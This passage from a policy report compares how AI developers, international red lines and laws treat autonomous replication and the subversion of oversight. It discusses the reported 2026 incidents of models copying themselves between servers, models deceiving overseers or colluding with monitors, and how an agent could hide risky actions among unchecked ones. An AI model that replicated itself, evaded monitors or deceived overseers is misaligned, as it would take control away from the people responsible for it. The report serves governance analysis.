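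Anthropic thought governments accounted for most of the sabotage risk outside AI developers. But its low estimate assumed that no major government relied heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions, and it said credible evidence to the contrary would cast doubt on the assessment.

This ranking covers only the risk from Anthropic's own models, which are closed. None of the eight pathways involves a hobbyist downloading an open-weight model and telling it to survive, because Anthropic's security and monitoring couldn't prevent that. The report is therefore good evidence of how Anthropic ranks the dangers of Claude, but weak evidence about ARA in general. Eight months later, Anthropic researchers were warning about replicators built on other companies' open-weight models.

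### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI originally tracked replication under "Model Autonomy". Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split that category into three. AI self-improvement remained a tracked category, with thresholds that require safeguards. Long-range autonomy and ARA became research categories, for which OpenAI develops threat models and tests but sets no such thresholds. OpenAI explained that the threat models for these two were "not yet sufficiently mature".

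A danger must meet five criteria to be tracked. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, a way to measure the relevant ability, and a threat model in which the harm is severe. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could cause it with the tools of 2021. Lastly, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

ARA does well on some of these criteria. Laboratories can measure many of the skills, and a population of models that nobody can eradicate is a strong candidate for irremediable harm. Severity is harder to establish, because OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion in damage, would fall far short. Amodei's botnet might qualify, but he gave few details of how it would come about. OpenAI's complaint about immature threat models was fair in 2025 and is only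 slightly less so now.

The definition also excludes abilities from OpenAI's tracked categories, such as cybersecurity. A model counts as capable of ARA only if it can cause severe harm by surviving, replicating and committing crimes without those abilities. A model that spread by sophisticated hacking, as in the most worrying scenarios, would therefore mostly count as a cybersecurity problem. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but it makes replication look less important than it would if OpenAI counted everything a replicating model might do.

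The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects strongly to the demotion and cites the then-new RepliBench as a sign that autonomous replication was close. The 2026 replication results bear this out in terms of ability, but they don't resolve OpenAI's other doubt, about how replication would lead to severe harm.

OpenAI also made "undermining safeguards" a research category, so subversion didn't take replication's place. The category covers models that deceive their overseers, collude with other models that are supposed to watch them, or plant weaknesses in safety code. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, saying in its announcement that it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out this removal. OpenAI returned to the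 subject in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists both "harmful manipulation" and "loss of control" as risks.

The attack on Hugging Face soon tested the main framework. Experts thought OpenAI's models might have crossed into a category so dangerous that the company's own policy required a temporary halt (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). By August OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework (eWeek, 2026, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*). ARA could rank higher again in that version.

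Google DeepMind took a similar path. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, it set a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. In February 2025 it replaced that threshold with two for "instrumental reasoning", which concern whether a model can understand its situation and evade oversight well enough to undermine human control. DeepMind said it aimed to detect when a model could first do this without added safeguards, a broader concern than copying. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings. DeepMind treats manipulation mainly as a way people might misuse a model, so the threshold fits a human faction using a model better than a model with its own aims.

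### The red lines

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on five red lines. One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The others concern power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and deceiving designers or regulators about any of these dangers. The lines on power-seeking and deception cover much of what a model subverting human institutions would do.

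AI has already crossed the replication line, if the line is read literally. It forbids the ability to replicate as well as the act, and by 2025 the Fudan team had found that ability in several open-weight models. No government responded by banning those models. A line that forbade only the act would be more realistic, although a copy would already be running by the time anyone saw a model cross it.

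The Fudan paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, also claims that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic place self-replication at the highest level of risk in their threat models. This was out of date for Anthropic when the paper appeared in March 2025, because the company had dropped its self-replication threshold five months earlier. The paper is correct that international statements often list replication as a red line.

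The Shanghai AI Laboratory includes both threats in its risk framework. It placed replication in the yellow zone, below the red lines for risks it considers intolerable. Liu and colleagues list seven areas that the laboratory's first report assessed under this framework, including self-replication, strategic deception, and persuasion and manipulation. The laboratory doesn't treat replication as more important than the others.

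Replication probably stays on these lists because a ban on it would make a good diplomatic rule, though being easy to police doesn't make it the greater danger. Inspectors can check whether a second copy is running, and few honest businesses need a model that copies itself without permission. A treaty against slanted advice would be much harder to write, because two inspectors could read the same ministerial briefing and disagree about whether it was slanted.

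### Laws and official reports

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, company policies served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

The EU comes closest to naming both threats. The preamble to the AI Act mentions the risk of models making copies of themselves. The Act's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to assess the risk of loss of control, and it includes self-replication as one possible cause. They must also assess the risk of harmful manipulation, including of "high-stakes decision-makers". Signing is voluntary, but companies are legally required to manage serious risks from the largest models.

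SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, doesn't mention replication, but it counts a model evading the control of its developer or user as a possible cause of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also requires large developers to explain how they manage the risks of using their own models internally, such as a model getting around oversight. Ngo and Hubinger worry about this kind of subversion, but the law covers it only inside AI companies and places no similar duty on, for example, a ministry that delegates its briefings to a model.

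OpenAI's governance framework defines loss of control by combining the European code and SB 53. The part from the European code covers the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model. The part from SB 53 covers autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A model copy that funds itself through fraud might fit the SB 53 part even if it obeys the hobbyist who launched it.

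Both laws could still miss the models most likely to replicate on scattered hardware. A common rule of thumb puts the calculations needed to train a model at six times its weights times its training tokens. The Qwen model that copied itself from server to server has 27 billion weights. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the figure Liu and colleagues give for a much larger Qwen model, training took

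6 × (27 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 calculations.

The EU presumes that a model poses serious risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's law applies above 10^26. The European Commission can designate a smaller model, but somebody would first have to notice that it was dangerous. These thresholds suit a law about subversion better than one about autonomous replication, since AI companies and ministries generally want the largest models.

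Congress hasn't set a comparable federal standard. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would have the Department of Energy test advanced models, including for loss of control. Official Chinese guidance from 2024 warns that AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and try to seize control from humans, but it isn't binding. China's binding AI rules mostly concern content and consumer services.

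The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, doesn't rank the two threats. It describes loss of control as a possibility on which experts disagree widely, and judges that current systems lack the necessary abilities but are improving. On manipulation, it finds that AI-written content can be as persuasive as human writing in experiments, and that real-world use of AI to manipulate people is documented but not widespread. The report came out in February 2026, before Palisade's replication results and the attack on Hugging Face.

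The table shows how the main documents treat the two threats.

| Document | Replication | Subversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 policy | Trigger for stronger protections | No threshold |
| Anthropic, 2024 policy | An example in brackets | Mentioned as a future concern |
| Anthropic, February 2026 risk report | One pathway of eight | The main subject |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Research category | Partly, as a research category |
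| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No separate threshold | Manipulation and undermining control |
| Beijing statement, 2024 | Red line | Partly, through power-seeking and deception |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | A cause of loss of control | Manipulation and loss of control |
| California's SB 53 | Not named | Inside AI companies |

### Measures and their costs

Most of the measures that people have proposed work mainly against one of the threats.

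| Measure | Threat | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on releasing open weights | Replication | Less competition, privacy and outside research |
| Identity checks for renting processors | Replication | Less privacy and more paperwork for honest customers |
| More secure household devices | Replication | Higher prices for the cheapest products |
| Audits | Subversion | Outsiders need access to sensitive systems |
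| Limits on delegated authority | Subversion | Slower work |
| Several independent models | Subversion | Higher costs, and some work goes to weaker models |
| Weight security | Both | Slower research |
| Alignment testing | Both | Time, computing power and possible false reassurance |

Limiting open weights is the most contentious of these. According to data that Liu and colleagues cite, in late 2025 open-weight models handled about a third of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending its records to another company, and a small country can avoid depending on a foreign supplier. Outside researchers can also examine the weights, and that kind of access helped audit teams find a hidden objective. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended monitoring open-weight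 models because it thought the evidence didn't yet justify restricting them.

Restrictions also can't recall files that people have already downloaded, and they would do little unless China joined, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Small replicators on household devices don't seem dangerous enough to justify a general ban. The case for restricting a model would be much stronger if it could break into data centres by itself. Developers could test for that ability before release, although somebody might later fine-tune a model that narrowly lacked it.

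Identity checks would be less intrusive if they applied only to large rentals. A rule covering customers who rent eight or more H100s for over a week would exempt most students and small businesses, but would still make it harder for a copy of a frontier-sized model to rent the hardware it needs. It wouldn't stop a 27-billion-weight model running on a single processor. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, mainly to stop foreign hackers from using their servers.

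Securing household devices is easier to justify because it would reduce ordinary botnets even if no AI ever replicates in the wild. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to sell connected products with secure default settings and to provide security updates.

Limits on delegated authority quickly take up a lot of human time. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one, approvals take more than eight hours. Checking only the riskiest 5 per cent would take 25 minutes, but somebody has to decide which actions are risky. If the agent decides, it can hide any action it chooses among the 950 that nobody checks.

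Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, companies should have controls that even the chief executive can't get around, which would make it harder for a small faction to use AI to seize power. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. This is more practical than having people read all the logs, but it relies on AI for another important task.

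For its most dangerous thresholds, Anthropic also recommends weight security roughly equal to the fourth of RAND's five levels, which is meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers. One simple method is to cap outgoing data. If a company allowed only 10 gigabytes of unexplained traffic a day, copying a one-terabyte model would take 100 days. Researchers with good reasons to move large files would have to ask permission. Audits make the weights harder to secure because every outsider with access could leak them, so auditors may have to work on the company's premises.

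Alignment testing could reveal tendencies both to escape and to mislead, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's own testing gave no advance warning of the 2026 incidents.
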